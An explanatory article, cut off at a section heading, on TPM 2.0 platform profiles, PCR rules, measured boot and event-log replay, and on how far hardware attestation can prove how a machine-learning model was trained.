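# TPM 2.0 platform profiles and hardware-rooted attestation for machine learning pipelines

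## What a computer can prove about the software it runs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small protected component of a computer that keeps a tamper-evident record of the software the computer loaded and signs that record so that somebody elsewhere can check it. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the TPM standards. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard. The TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) explains that others are code that the main processor runs in a special mode, using memory that ordinary software cannot reach. In remote attestation, a distant party obtains the TPM's record and judges it. The TCG's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* defines attestation as determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorized modifications. A bank, for instance, can have its servers reject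 any machine that fails the check.

It is harder to say whether the same evidence can support claims about how somebody trained, tested and deployed an AI model. For example, a firm might fine-tune an open-weight language model on a server rented from a cloud provider. It downloads the published weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) and trains them further on its own data. Some weeks later, an auditor asks which data, code and starting weights the firm used. The auditor cannot visit the data centre, and a visit would show little anyway, since the training is over and the machine probably has another customer. The firm can send its logs, but it wrote them itself and could just as easily have named a different dataset. The auditor needs evidence that the firm could not simply have made up.

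### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The firm can therefore send the auditor 32 bytes instead of several terabytes of training data. If the auditor later gets the data, they can hash it to check whether it is the dataset the firm named. An auditor who never gets a copy learns almost nothing from the hash, and even a matching hash does not show that any program read the file. A *measurement* is a hash that a computer takes of code or data before using it.

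A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a private key signed an exact message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which is used for the check. If the firm signs its list of hashes with its own key, the auditor can show that the firm vouched for the list, which may matter in court, but the signed list is no better evidence of what the server did than an unsigned one. The signature has to come from a key that the firm cannot use as it likes, and a TPM holds such keys.

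The auditor still needs to know that a given public key belongs to a TPM and not to a program on the firm's laptop. For this, the auditor relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement about a key. Here, the TPM maker states that the key is in a TPM it built. The auditor checks the certificate with the maker's public key, which may have its own certificate, and so on up the chain to a "trust anchor", a key that the auditor has decided to accept without further proof. Each TPM is identified by a long-term key called its endorsement key. According to the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 library, an endorsement key without a certificate from a trusted entity has the same trust properties as any key generated in software.

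### Roots of trust

A root of trust is a component whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume, because no component beneath it checks it. The 2019 library requires three, each with a different function.

- **Measuring.** The root of trust for measurement takes the first hashes. It is normally the main processor, running the first instructions that execute after a reset.
- **Storing.** The root of trust for storage is the TPM's shielded memory. Measurements go into platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can add to but can never set to a value of its choosing.
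- **Reporting.** The root of trust for reporting signs a digest of selected contents of that memory, and the endorsement key gives it an identity.

A TPM does not measure software itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023 as RFC 9334, explains that a TPM does not actively collect anything, so another component has to feed it values. Popular accounts get this wrong. For example, *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux*, an essay by a co-founder of the Enarx security project, says that the TPM itself hashes the firmware. Because the TPM relies on the values it receives, an attacker who controls the first instructions can feed it the hashes of clean firmware while running something else, and the TPM's signature over that false record will be genuine. For this reason,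 the 2019 library includes more than the chip in its list of what must be trusted. The list also includes the storage that holds the first instructions, the path from there to the processor, and the path between the processor and the TPM, all of which are inside the cloud provider's building when the server is rented.

An outsider cannot observe whether a root of trust is behaving properly, but can learn how it was built. A certificate can name the TPM's manufacturer and the level of security evaluation it passed, and a second certificate, from the server's maker, can give assurance that the TPM was correctly installed in a compliant machine. The *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) states that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself, so an outside party has to vouch for it. The auditor therefore ultimately relies on the reputation of a few manufacturers and on the experts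 who examined their products.

Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles*, a revision of TPM version 1.2, is dated 2 October 2003. The data structures of that version tied it to one public-key algorithm, RSA, and one hash function, SHA-1, which cryptographers have since broken. Version 2.0, which accepts a wide range of algorithms, came out in 2014 together with the PC Client Platform TPM Profile. Computer Weekly's *TCG releases TPM 2 specification for improved security* described the profile as the first of a series of specifications for building TPMs into products. Version 2.0 became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889:2015, and Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, of March 2026, as the latest edition. According to Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026),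 that edition adds two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, one of them for the keys that sign attestations.

### Recording and refusing

The record grows in stages, starting with the first instructions the computer runs. Each stage measures the next by hashing it before handing over control, and the design must prevent a stage from altering its own measurement in the record. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a machine with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The start-up code measures the bootloader and then runs it, and the bootloader does the same with the kernel. The kernel could then measure an application, which in the auditor's case would be the training program.

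Measured boot records the software a computer loads but doesn't block any of it. The philosophy in the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 library is that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. A server that loads malicious code at start-up will boot as usual and record the code's hash, which is useful only if someone checks the record.

Secure boot blocks unapproved code from running as a machine starts. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version found on most PCs and servers, where the firmware follows the UEFI standard. The firmware holds a list of allowed certificates and hashes and a list of denied ones, and it runs code only if the code matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. These checks happen inside the machine, and Secure Boot cannot by itself attest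 its state to an outside party. The system's owner or, by default, Microsoft chooses what goes on the allow list, and the auditor has no say in it.

Secure Boot and TPM attestation work well together because firmware can record the Secure Boot lists in a PCR, which lets an auditor check which lists the machine held from a signed TPM record. But the two are enabled separately, and the NSA warns administrators not to assume that TPM attestation means Secure Boot is on. The machine's own status message is also weak evidence. On computers infected with BlackLotus, malware that runs during start-up, Secure Boot appeared active and enforcing although it had lost access to both lists from the bootloader stage onward.

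The phrase "trusted boot" is best avoided because *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* uses it for measured boot, while the Linux essay uses it for a start-up that halts when a measurement is wrong.

### Integrity, provenance and quality

If the hash of the starting weights that the auditor receives matches the hash on the developer's website, the match establishes integrity, meaning that the file is unchanged. It does not establish provenance, meaning what data, code, process and machine produced the file. The developer's signature would also show who released the weights, but not how they were produced. Neither the hash nor the signature shows whether the model is good or safe.

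Software can be intact and come from a known source yet still be unsafe, and attackers have exploited confusion between these properties. *Peacock* (Cochavi Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) recounts how BlackLotus bypassed Secure Boot by using a bootloader that was validly signed but vulnerable. Hashes have the same limitation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) concedes that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code, and that an opaque hash doesn't protect a customer against a state that compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. This is a striking admission from the body that promotes the technology, and it seems right. A verifier can check a hash against a list, but a match means little unless someone had a reason to put that hash on the list.

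Slides from the Trusted Computing Group (2024) quote two definitions of "attestation" from NIST, the US standards institute. In the first, attestation is a signature over measurements held in hardware, which the requester then checks. In the second, it is a statement that someone has shown specified requirements to be met, and the slides associate this sense with the origin of software. A TPM supplies the first kind but the auditor wants the second, so the remaining work is to get from signed measurements to a statement about where the software came from.

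### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

RFC 9334 names the parties involved in attestation. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises that evidence against a policy and issues a result, which the *relying party* uses to make a decision. In the example, the rented server is the attester and the auditor is the relying party. *Endorsers*, typically manufacturers, vouch to the verifier for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, and *reference value providers* give the verifier the measurements that approved software should produce.

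The choice of verifier matters because one organisation can hold several roles. If the cloud provider runs both the server and the verifier, the auditor relies on the provider both to report the machine's state and to judge it. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" arrangement, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the "background check" arrangement, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The background check suits a suspicious auditor better because the auditor, as the relying party, chooses where to send the evidence.

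The document also distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about that system. A verifier can report on trustworthiness and leave the auditor to decide whether to trust the system. The Linux essay makes a related point about cloud customers, who depend on the provider both to measure correctly and to have built something that deserves trust. Attestation can help with the measuring, but it does much less for a customer who doubts the design.

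In one use case listed in RFC 9334, a manufacturer wants to keep its machine learning model secret, so its server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. This is easier than the auditor's job because the manufacturer only needs to know the device's current state, while the auditor needs to know what a machine did weeks ago, with which files, and whether it produced a particular set of weights.

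### From a signed record to a claim about a model

In the example, a provenance claim might be that the firm produced these final weights by running this training code on this dataset, starting from these published weights, on this server. The claim identifies each file by its hash. Inferring from TPM evidence that the claim is true requires five premises.

1. The PCRs record everything that mattered when the server started.
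2. The signature over the PCR values comes from a genuine TPM, and that TPM is in the server in question.
3. The software that the record identifies is acceptable.
4. That software measured the workload (the training program, its data and its weights), and the workload ran as measured.
5. The measured items are the ones that the provenance claim names.

Therefore the claim is true.

Each premise can fail while the other four hold. Firmware may leave a component out of the record. The firm may own a second, untampered server and present that machine's genuine signature as the rented one's. RFC 9334 requires protection against accepting evidence from a different and perhaps more trustworthy environment in this way. The recorded kernel may be an authentic release with a known vulnerability. The firm may swap the training script after the system measures it, so the record no longer matches the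 script that runs. Finally, the record may be accurate, but the dataset in it may be a cleaned version of the one the firm described to the auditor.

The evidence required also depends on the wording of the claim. Showing that a firm trained on a particular dataset requires evidence that the program read it. Showing that the firm trained on nothing else requires evidence that the measured software would have recorded or refused any other input, so this claim depends far more on the fourth premise.

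If the auditor gives each of the five premises a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all five hold is between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on how much the failures tend to occur together. The premises are also unlikely to be equally doubtful. TCG's definition of attestation covers an authentic device, a known configuration and known software, which the premises about the boot record, the signature and the acceptability of the software address, but it does not mention datasets or weights.

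## What a TPM 2.0 platform profile fixes

To interpret the values in the rented server's PCRs, the auditor needs to know how many PCRs the TPM has, which hash function extends them and which software can reset them. The general TPM standard leaves these open, and a platform profile fixes them for one type of machine.

### The Library, the TPM profile and the firmware profile

The TPM Library defines everything a TPM can do, including its commands and data structures. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* selects from the Library. It explains that a platform profile specifies which commands and algorithms are mandatory on a specific type of machine, and which interfaces the machine uses to communicate with the TPM. The PC Client Platform Firmware Profile (PFP) defines how firmware uses the TPM, including which measurement goes into which PCR.

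The Library defines TPM2_Quote, the command that makes a TPM sign selected PCR values, and Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft of PTP version 1.07, lists it as mandatory. The auditor can therefore expect a quote from any compliant TPM. The same specification lists TPM2_Commit, which supports anonymous attestation, as optional, so an audit cannot rely on every server offering it. In anonymous attestation, a TPM proves that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

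The PTP sets requirements only for the TPM and is written for TPM manufacturers, while the PFP is written for companies that build computers. A server can contain a compliant TPM and still have firmware that sends it no measurements. The two documents also have separate release schedules. The latest PFP the Trusted Computing Group lists is version 1.06, from December 2023, so the firmware rules are more than two years older than the current TPM rules.

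### The profile that AI servers follow

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has separate work groups for mobile, server, vehicle and virtualized platforms. The mobile specifications allow a TPM to run as protected code on a phone's main processor. The automotive "thin" profile trims the requirements for small control units in vehicles. The specifications for virtualized platforms describe how a host can give each virtual machine its own TPM. For servers, TCG wrote a generic specification and supplements such as the *TCG Itanium Architecture Based Server Specification*, which covers a processor family that Intel has since discontinued.

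Server makers mostly build to the PTP and PFP, although both are named for the "PC client". Intel's guide to its D50TNP server family gives the PTP as its TPM reference. Arm's *Base Boot Security Requirements* (2025) is stricter, requiring a conforming system that uses a TPM for measured boot to fill PCRs 0 to 7 as the PFP directs. TianoCore, the open-source project behind much UEFI firmware, uses the same TPM code for PCs and servers, and its *Checklist for Platform Developers* includes setting the platform class to client or server. The PC Client numbering also appears in network equipment. The manual for NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which link the servers of an AI cluster, assigns the firmware to PCR 0, the bootloader chain to PCR 4 and the Secure Boot policy to PCR 7.

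Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators control the machine remotely. According to TianoCore's *Looking Forward*, this controller may have its own TPM, for which a TCG server specification assigns the PCRs differently from the PC Client map. PCR 4 has no use there yet, and PCR 8 is for the controller's operating system. An auditor who applied the PC Client map to a quote from the controller's TPM would misread it.

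A server can also have a TPM that is turned off. NVIDIA's *Updating the TPM Firmware* warns that TPM support is off by default on the DGX B300, a server built for AI work. An administrator can turn it on in the firmware's setup screen or through the management controller. A customer who rents the machine would not normally have access to either, so the firm in the example needs to ask the cloud provider about this before training starts. If the TPM is off during the training run, the missing record can't be produced later.

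### Versions of the PTP

TCG announced the first PTP in 2014, and the change history in the draft of version 1.07 dates that first PTP's release to January 2015. Later versions have mostly raised the minimum cryptographic strength. In the table, the date of version 1.05 comes from *Compliance with specification*, a page by the open firmware project Dasharo, and the date of version 1.06 comes from Arm.

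| PTP version | Date | Library version | Main cryptographic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | January 2015 | 0.99 | Initial release |
| 1.03 | May 2017 | 1.38 | AES-256 encryption mandatory |
| 1.04 | February 2020 | 1.38 | SHA-384 and the P-384 elliptic curve mandatory |
| 1.05 | September 2020 | 1.59 | RSA-3072 mandatory |
| 1.06 | April 2025 | 1.59 or later | Triple DES encryption forbidden |
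| 1.07 | 2026 | 1.85 or later | SHA-1 forbidden; SHA-512, ML-KEM and ML-DSA mandatory |

A TPM reports its profile version in reply to an ordinary query, and for version 1.07 the value is 0x00000107. This reply is unsigned, so it is more useful to the server's administrator than to a remote auditor.

The draft dates from 8 December 2025. TCG had published the final text by 13 July 2026, when it issued errata for it. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), in its second edition of 27 August, quotes the published wording in several places, and the algorithm entries it quotes match the draft, including the mistakes. The draft and the published version both recommend that a TPM support "ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65, or ML-DSA-87". This wording suggests that the weakest of the three would be enough, although the previous sentence rules that out. The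 errata change "or" to "and". None of the corrections changes the number of PCRs, the mandatory hash functions or the minimum storage.

The draft and the published text differ in one respect that affects attestation. The draft has a section on four named storage slots in the TPM. Firmware can use two of them to record details specific to one machine or one start-up, such as serial numbers, and the other two to protect the integrity of the event log. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) dropped this section from the published version by accident. TCG did not mention the omission in its July errata, but in the August edition it restored the text from version 1.06 and said that the section's requirements still apply. However, the errata are by their own terms not binding until TCG puts them into a new version, so for now a manufacturer could follow the published 1.07 exactly and ignore these rules.

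### Hash functions, keys and storage in version 1.07

A compliant TPM has at least 24 PCRs, numbered 0 to 23, in every bank. A bank is a set of PCRs that use the same hash function. The Trusted Computing Group's draft requires support for both SHA-256 and SHA-384 in PCRs. A TPM with room for only one bank must use SHA-384 by default, and a TPM with several must enable both functions. SHA-512 is mandatory as a general hash function but optional for PCRs.

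When a TPM has more than one bank, firmware has to extend all of them, a rule Arm states explicitly. If firmware extended only the SHA-256 bank, the SHA-384 bank would still hold its starting values when the operating system took over. Malicious software could then extend that bank with the hashes of a clean start-up and get a genuine TPM quote of a false record.

Version 1.07 of the profile forbids SHA-1 for any purpose. Attackers can construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so somebody could submit a harmless program for approval and later run a malicious one that has the same measurement. The ban doesn't apply to TPMs already in service under older versions, some of which still have a SHA-1 bank, so the auditor should check which bank a quote covers.

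For signatures and encryption, a TPM must support 3,072-bit RSA keys and the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384, and must not support 1,024-bit RSA keys. Version 1.07 adds two algorithms that NIST standardized to resist quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. A TPM must support ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, and ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. In each pair, the higher number indicates stronger security.

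These algorithms need more space. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA-3072. The draft therefore requires a TPM to accept a single stored item of at least 8,500 bytes. It also requires at least 11,026 bytes for stored data, spread over as many as 68 items, and a further 6,896 bytes for keys. The sample calculation behind the 11,026-byte figure includes an 8,000-byte certificate, which contains a 4,627-byte signature and a 1,568-byte ML-KEM-1024 public key. TCG also had to raise the message size limit on one of the two TPM interfaces. Private keys can take less space, since a TPM can keep an ML-DSA key as a 32-byte seed, while the draft allows 3,072 bytes for an RSA-3072 key.

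Even with the extra room, the total allowance is less than 20 kilobytes. A list of SHA-256 hashes for a million training files would take 32 megabytes, so it must be stored on an ordinary disk, and the TPM can hold at most a hash of the list.

### Localities

Some PCRs accept changes only from certain parts of the computer. To enforce this, the PTP defines five localities, numbered 0 to 4, that identify where a command came from. Each locality has its own range of memory addresses, so the TPM treats a command sent to an address in locality 2's range as coming from locality 2.

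Locality 0 is for normal start-up and what follows from it, including the usual operating system and its applications. The other localities are mainly for *dynamic launch*, in which the processor of a running computer starts a fresh chain of measurements without a reboot. The processor puts itself into a known state, measures a piece of software and starts it, so the new record does not depend on what ran earlier. Locality 4 usually belongs to the processor's microcode, which begins the launch. Localities 1 and 2 belong to the operating system that the launch starts, and locality 3 is for optional auxiliary components.

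The Trusted Computing Group's draft gives these assignments in an informative comment, which explains but does not bind, and says they are arbitrary and depend on the system. It also cautions that a TPM has no information about how a locality relates to a component. The TPM receives only an address, so the chipset and the operating system have to stop ordinary software from writing to the addresses for locality 4. If they fail, the TPM will accept the forged label. Arm requires hardware protection of locality 4 in PC-class machines built to its specifications. For a separate TPM chip, it recommends a service in the processor's protected mode that handles every access for the software.

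A higher locality can also seize the TPM from a lower one and abort the command in progress. The Trusted Computing Group has issued errata correcting the details of this procedure in version 1.07.

### Which software can reset which PCR

Unlike the usual assignment of localities, the PCR rules are binding. The table condenses those in the Trusted Computing Group's draft.

| PCR | Use | Value at power-on | What can reset it | Localities that can extend it |
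|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Normal start-up | Zeros | Only a restart of the TPM | 0–4 |
| 16 | Debugging | Zeros | Software at localities 0–3 | 0–4 |
| 17–18 | Dynamic launch | Ones | Dynamic launch | 2–4 |
| 19 | Dynamic launch | Ones | Dynamic launch | 2–3 |
| 20 | Dynamic launch | Ones | Dynamic launch, or software at localities 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 21–22 | Dynamically launched operating system | Ones | Dynamic launch, or software at localities 2–3 | 2 |
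| 23 | Applications | Zeros | Software at localities 0–3 | 0–4 |

PCR 0 is a slight exception because its starting value also depends on the locality that sent the start-up command or on a measurement the hardware took before that command.

No software can clear PCRs 0 to 15 while the machine runs, but any software that can reach the TPM can extend them. TCG chose not to protect PCRs with passwords because PCs have to start quickly, and a compliant TPM rejects attempts to add one. An intruder with administrator rights on the rented server could therefore corrupt the record by extending PCR 4 with arbitrary data. The intruder could not restore an earlier value, so a verifier checking the quote would find a mismatch.

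Sleep needs special treatment because the TPM may lose power while the rest of the record is still valid. Before the machine sleeps, the operating system tells the TPM to save PCRs 0 to 15. On waking, the first code to run tells the TPM either to restore the saved values or to start again from zero. That code is already part of the root of trust for measurement, so the auditor does not have to trust any additional components.

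PCRs 17 to 22 start with every bit set to one, and a dynamic launch sets them to zero before it extends the first measurement into PCR 17. This lets a verifier tell from the value of PCR 17 whether a launch took place. Software that extended PCR 17 without a launch would hash the measurement with a string of ones instead of zeros and get a different result.

PCRs 16 and 23 offer much weaker evidence because ordinary software can reset them. Suppose the firm's server records the hash of the training program in PCR 23. The firm could run an altered program, reset PCR 23, extend it with the hash of the approved program and then request a quote. The TPM would correctly sign the register's value, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that the approved program had done the training. An auditor who relies on PCR 23 therefore has to trust the software that controls access to the TPM, which matters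 when choosing a PCR to record a workload.

### How much "hardware root of trust" promises

The Trusted Computing Group's website describes the TPM as a "hardware-based root of trust". However, the scope statement of the group's draft PTP allows a compliant TPM to be hardware, firmware or software, and adds that hardware requirements may not apply to the last two. A compliant TPM is a root of trust in any of these forms, but showing that it is hardware-based requires separate evidence.

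That evidence would normally start with the endorsement key's certificate, which the draft does not require manufacturers to install. So a TPM can meet every requirement of the profile and still leave the auditor unable to distinguish it from a program on the firm's laptop. A manufacturer that does install certificates must supply at least one for a conventional key (RSA-3072 or P-384) and one for an ML-KEM key, though it may deliver the ML-KEM certificate in a later firmware update. An auditor who wants hardware-backed evidence should require the certificate in addition to TPM 2.0 compliance.

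Even a TPM on a separate chip runs firmware, and the draft requires every TPM to support firmware upgrades. NVIDIA distributes TPM firmware for the DGX B300 as a separate package. The Library defines keys that depend on the TPM's firmware version, which would let a verifier detect a firmware change, but the PTP makes support for them optional. An ordinary endorsement key identifies the TPM and stays the same when the firmware changes, even if the update fixes a serious flaw.

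### Discrete, integrated and software TPMs

A discrete TPM is a chip in its own package, connected to the server's processor by a bus. The chip has its own memory and processor, so a flaw in the server's software does not directly expose its keys. However, a person with access to the motherboard can listen to the bus or insert a device that alters measurements on their way to the TPM, and Arm tells system makers to mitigate both attacks. The chip may also be easy to move. NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* shows how to swap the TPM in a DGX B200. A technician slides out the motherboard tray, tilts a network module out of the way and changes the part. This is convenient for repairs, but it means that the auditor cannot determine from a TPM's certificate alone which server the TPM is in.

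An integrated TPM runs inside the main chip, either on a security coprocessor or in a protected mode of the main processor, so there is no exposed bus to tap and no separate module to move. But the TPM depends on the isolation between the protected environment and the rest of the chip, and a flaw in that isolation could expose its keys.

Whoever controls the computer a software TPM runs on can read its keys or change its PCRs unless another mechanism prevents it. QEMU, an open-source computer emulator, gives virtual machines a TPM interface that follows PTP version 1.03, of 2017. This interface has only one locality, which leaves the dynamic-launch registers with little use. An operating system inside the virtual machine uses the same interface whatever protects the TPM behind it, so it cannot determine from the interface how the TPM is protected. This matters most for cloud providers' virtual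 TPMs, which vary in what protects them.

Which of the three is best depends on the attacker. A discrete TPM is a good choice if the auditor worries about malware on the server. If the auditor suspects the cloud provider, whose staff can open the case, an integrated TPM removes the easiest physical attacks. Arm asks designers to model the threats to the whole system whichever kind they use, and notes that compliance with its requirements does not show that a platform is secure.

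### What certification adds

The PTP describes how a TPM should behave, but a manufacturer can claim compliance without outside review. Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories evaluate security products, provides that review. Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) sets out what a laboratory should examine. The evaluation covers the TPM's hardware, firmware and user guidance, and the TPM must protect its stored keys against physical attack. A software-only TPM would not fit this description, so a certificate under the protection profile supports calling a TPM "hardware".

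The protection profile requires assurance level EAL4, on a scale from 1 to 7, with additions. The most important addition, AVA_VAN.4, requires evaluators to search methodically for weaknesses and the TPM to withstand attackers of "moderate" ability. EAL4 alone requires resistance only to less capable attackers. Another addition covers how the manufacturer handles reported flaws. Certification is far better evidence about the TPM than a datasheet, but the laboratory has not examined the bus on the provider's motherboard or the firmware that sends the measurements.

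TCG runs its own certification programme, which tests security and compliance with TCG specifications. Neither this programme nor the Common Criteria scheme has been fully updated for version 1.07. The Common Criteria document covers versions 1.59 and 1.83 of the Library, which lack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and TCG was still updating its programme in August 2026.

### Post-quantum TPMs and records that have to last

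A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public one. Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines two post-quantum cryptography (PQC) labels for buyers who want protection against this. A *PQC-ready* TPM meets the requirements of PTP 1.07. A *PQC-upgradable* TPM does not meet them yet, but its owner can securely upgrade it in the field to meet them. The upgrade itself has to be quantum-safe. If only an RSA signature protected the update, an attacker who could forge that signature could install their own firmware and take over the TPM despite its new algorithms.

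The labels should help, since Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* reports that some TPMs on the market advertise compliance without offering full protection. But until certification is available, buyers must rely mainly on the manufacturer's claim that a TPM deserves the label. TCG also applies "PQC-ready" only to the TPM, so the rest of the server may still use older cryptography, for example to check its firmware.

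Quantum computers threaten encryption and signatures on different timescales. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, which is why the Trusted Computing Group offers ML-KEM endorsement keys. A signature is safe until someone can forge it, so a bank that checks its servers every morning could switch to ML-DSA shortly before forgery becomes possible.

Provenance records may need to remain trustworthy long after they are signed. Suppose the rented server signs its PCR values with an RSA key in 2026, and in 2041 a court wants to know which data the firm used. If anyone can compute the private key by then, the firm could forge a quote that appears to date from 2026 and has a valid signature. Even an honest firm's genuine quote would no longer be convincing. Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) warns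 that platform identities, attestation keys and firmware measurements may need to stay secure for decades.

A PQC-ready TPM must still support RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so the label does not show which algorithm signed a particular quote. The auditor has to check the signature algorithm on the quote and on each certificate between the signing key and the trust anchor. Even if the quote is signed with ML-DSA, an RSA signature on one of those certificates could let a future forger issue a false certificate for their own key.

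Firms with older TPMs can instead deposit a hash of each quote and its certificates with an independent archive, or in a public log, while forgery is still impractical. In 2041 the court could then rely on the archive's evidence that the quote existed in 2026, provided the archive has protected its records with something stronger than RSA.

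## How measured boot records the start-up of a machine

A quote is only as informative as the PCR values in it. The auditor's first premise is that those values record everything that mattered when the server started. Testing that premise requires knowing how a register of a few dozen bytes can record a whole start-up, and which components the firmware must record.

### The extend operation

Software changes a PCR by extending it. The TPM joins the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

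PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is the bank's hash function, and || joins two byte strings end to end. In a SHA-256 bank, the TPM hashes 64 bytes (32 from the register and 32 from the measurement) into 32, so the register never runs out of space, however many components the firmware measures.

A toy version with small numbers makes the behaviour easier to see. Let the register hold a number x between 0 and 100, and let extending it with a measurement d give

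x' = (7x + 3d + 1) mod 101

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 0, a measurement of 10 gives 31. A measurement of 20 then gives 7 × 31 + 3 × 20 + 1 = 278, which leaves 76. In the opposite order, the same two measurements give 61 and then 54. So the final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as on the measurements themselves.

The toy function is not secure, though. Suppose an approved start-up produces the value 76, but a server's current value is 54. To hide this, an attacker needs a d for which 7 × 54 + 3d + 1 leaves a remainder of 76. One solution is d = 0, so extending 54 with 0 produces 76. The attacker can solve the same equation for any current value and any target.

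An intruder who extends a PCR cannot restore its earlier value. With SHA-256, the only known way to find a measurement that would restore it is to guess, which would take around 2^256 attempts.

### From reset to operating system

Version 1.06 of the PFP, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), assigns each kind of measurement to a PCR.

| PCR | Subject | Typical contents |
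|---|---|---|
| 0 | Code from the server's manufacturer | Version of the first firmware block, the rest of the firmware, built-in drivers |
| 1 | Settings for that code | Boot order, processor microcode updates |
| 2 | Third-party code | Drivers on add-in cards |
| 3 | Settings for third-party code | A disk controller's drive assignments |
| 4 | Code that starts the operating system | Boot attempts, the operating system's loader |
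| 5 | Settings for that code | The disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer decides | Varies |
| 7 | Secure Boot policy | Whether Secure Boot is on, its keys and lists |
| 8–15 | The operating system | Varies |

*TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, TianoCore's guide to its firmware code, gives a simple rule for remembering what each PCR is for: even-numbered PCRs are for code and odd-numbered ones are for configuration, except for PCR 6.

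A TPM has more PCRs than attestation alone would need because the Trusted Computing Group divided them up mainly for *sealing*. The TPM releases a sealed secret only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. A company might seal a disk key only to PCR 0, so that installing a network card, which can change PCR 2, doesn't lock it out of its disks.

On a server that follows the profile, the start-up goes roughly like this:

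1. After a reset, the processor runs the first firmware block. This code records its own version in PCR 0, then hashes the next part of the firmware into PCR 0 before handing over to it. On some machines, the processor takes a measurement even earlier, before any of this firmware runs.
2. The main firmware sets up the hardware. It records the boot order and any microcode updates in PCR 1, although manufacturers may put the microcode in PCR 0 instead. It records the Secure Boot policy in PCR 7 before it runs any code that it has not authenticated as the manufacturer's own.
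3. The firmware loads drivers from add-in cards and hashes each one into PCR 2 before running it. Their settings go into PCR 3. A driver that wants to load another driver has to ask the firmware to do it, so the firmware still takes the hash.
4. The boot manager, which is part of the firmware, works through a list of places where it might find an operating system. It normally records each attempt in PCR 4. It then hashes the operating system's loader into the same register and runs it. If Secure Boot is on, the entry in the allow list that approved the loader goes into PCR 7.
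5. The loader starts the operating system and tells the firmware to end its start-up services, an event that the firmware records in PCR 5. PCRs 8 to 15 belong to the operating system, and the PFP sets no rules for what goes into them.

Firmware hashes a program before adjusting it to the memory address where it will run, since otherwise the same file could produce a different hash at each start. It leaves clock readings and fan speeds out of the PCRs for the same reason. It also leaves out serial numbers, so two servers of the same model with the same software and settings should end up with the same values. This makes it practical to compile a list of approved values, but the auditor can't tell from the PCRs alone which server they came from.

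### The event log and its replay

Firmware also keeps an event log in ordinary memory, because the auditor cannot tell from a PCR value alone what went into it. Each entry contains a PCR number, the event type, a hash for every active bank, and some data about the event.

Malware can edit ordinary memory, so a verifier checks the log by replaying it. The verifier starts from the PCR's initial value, applies the extend formula to each logged hash in turn and compares the result with the value in the quote. In the toy version, a log that lists 10 and then 20 replays to 76 and matches. A log that leaves out the 10 replays to 61, so the verifier knows that something is wrong. (A forger could submit 20, 10 and 0, which also replays to 76. The verifier relies on SHA-256 to rule this out.)

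A successful replay confirms the hashes and their order within each PCR, but not the order of events across different PCRs, because swapping an entry for PCR 2 with a neighbouring entry for PCR 3 changes neither PCR's computed value.

Replaying the event log confirms only some of the descriptive data in its entries. When firmware measures a loader, the hash covers the loader itself, but the data in the entry include where the file came from. An attacker could change that location and the replay would still match the PCRs. When firmware measures a Secure Boot setting, the hash covers the data in the entry, so the verifier can recompute it. Some entries are only informational and are never extended into a PCR. A verifier therefore has to know what the hash covers for each type of event.

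Mismatches can also have harmless causes. The operating system often copies the log before the firmware has finished measuring, so the firmware also records later events in a second table. A verifier that receives only the early copy will fail to reproduce some PCR values, even on a healthy server.

### The separator and the cap

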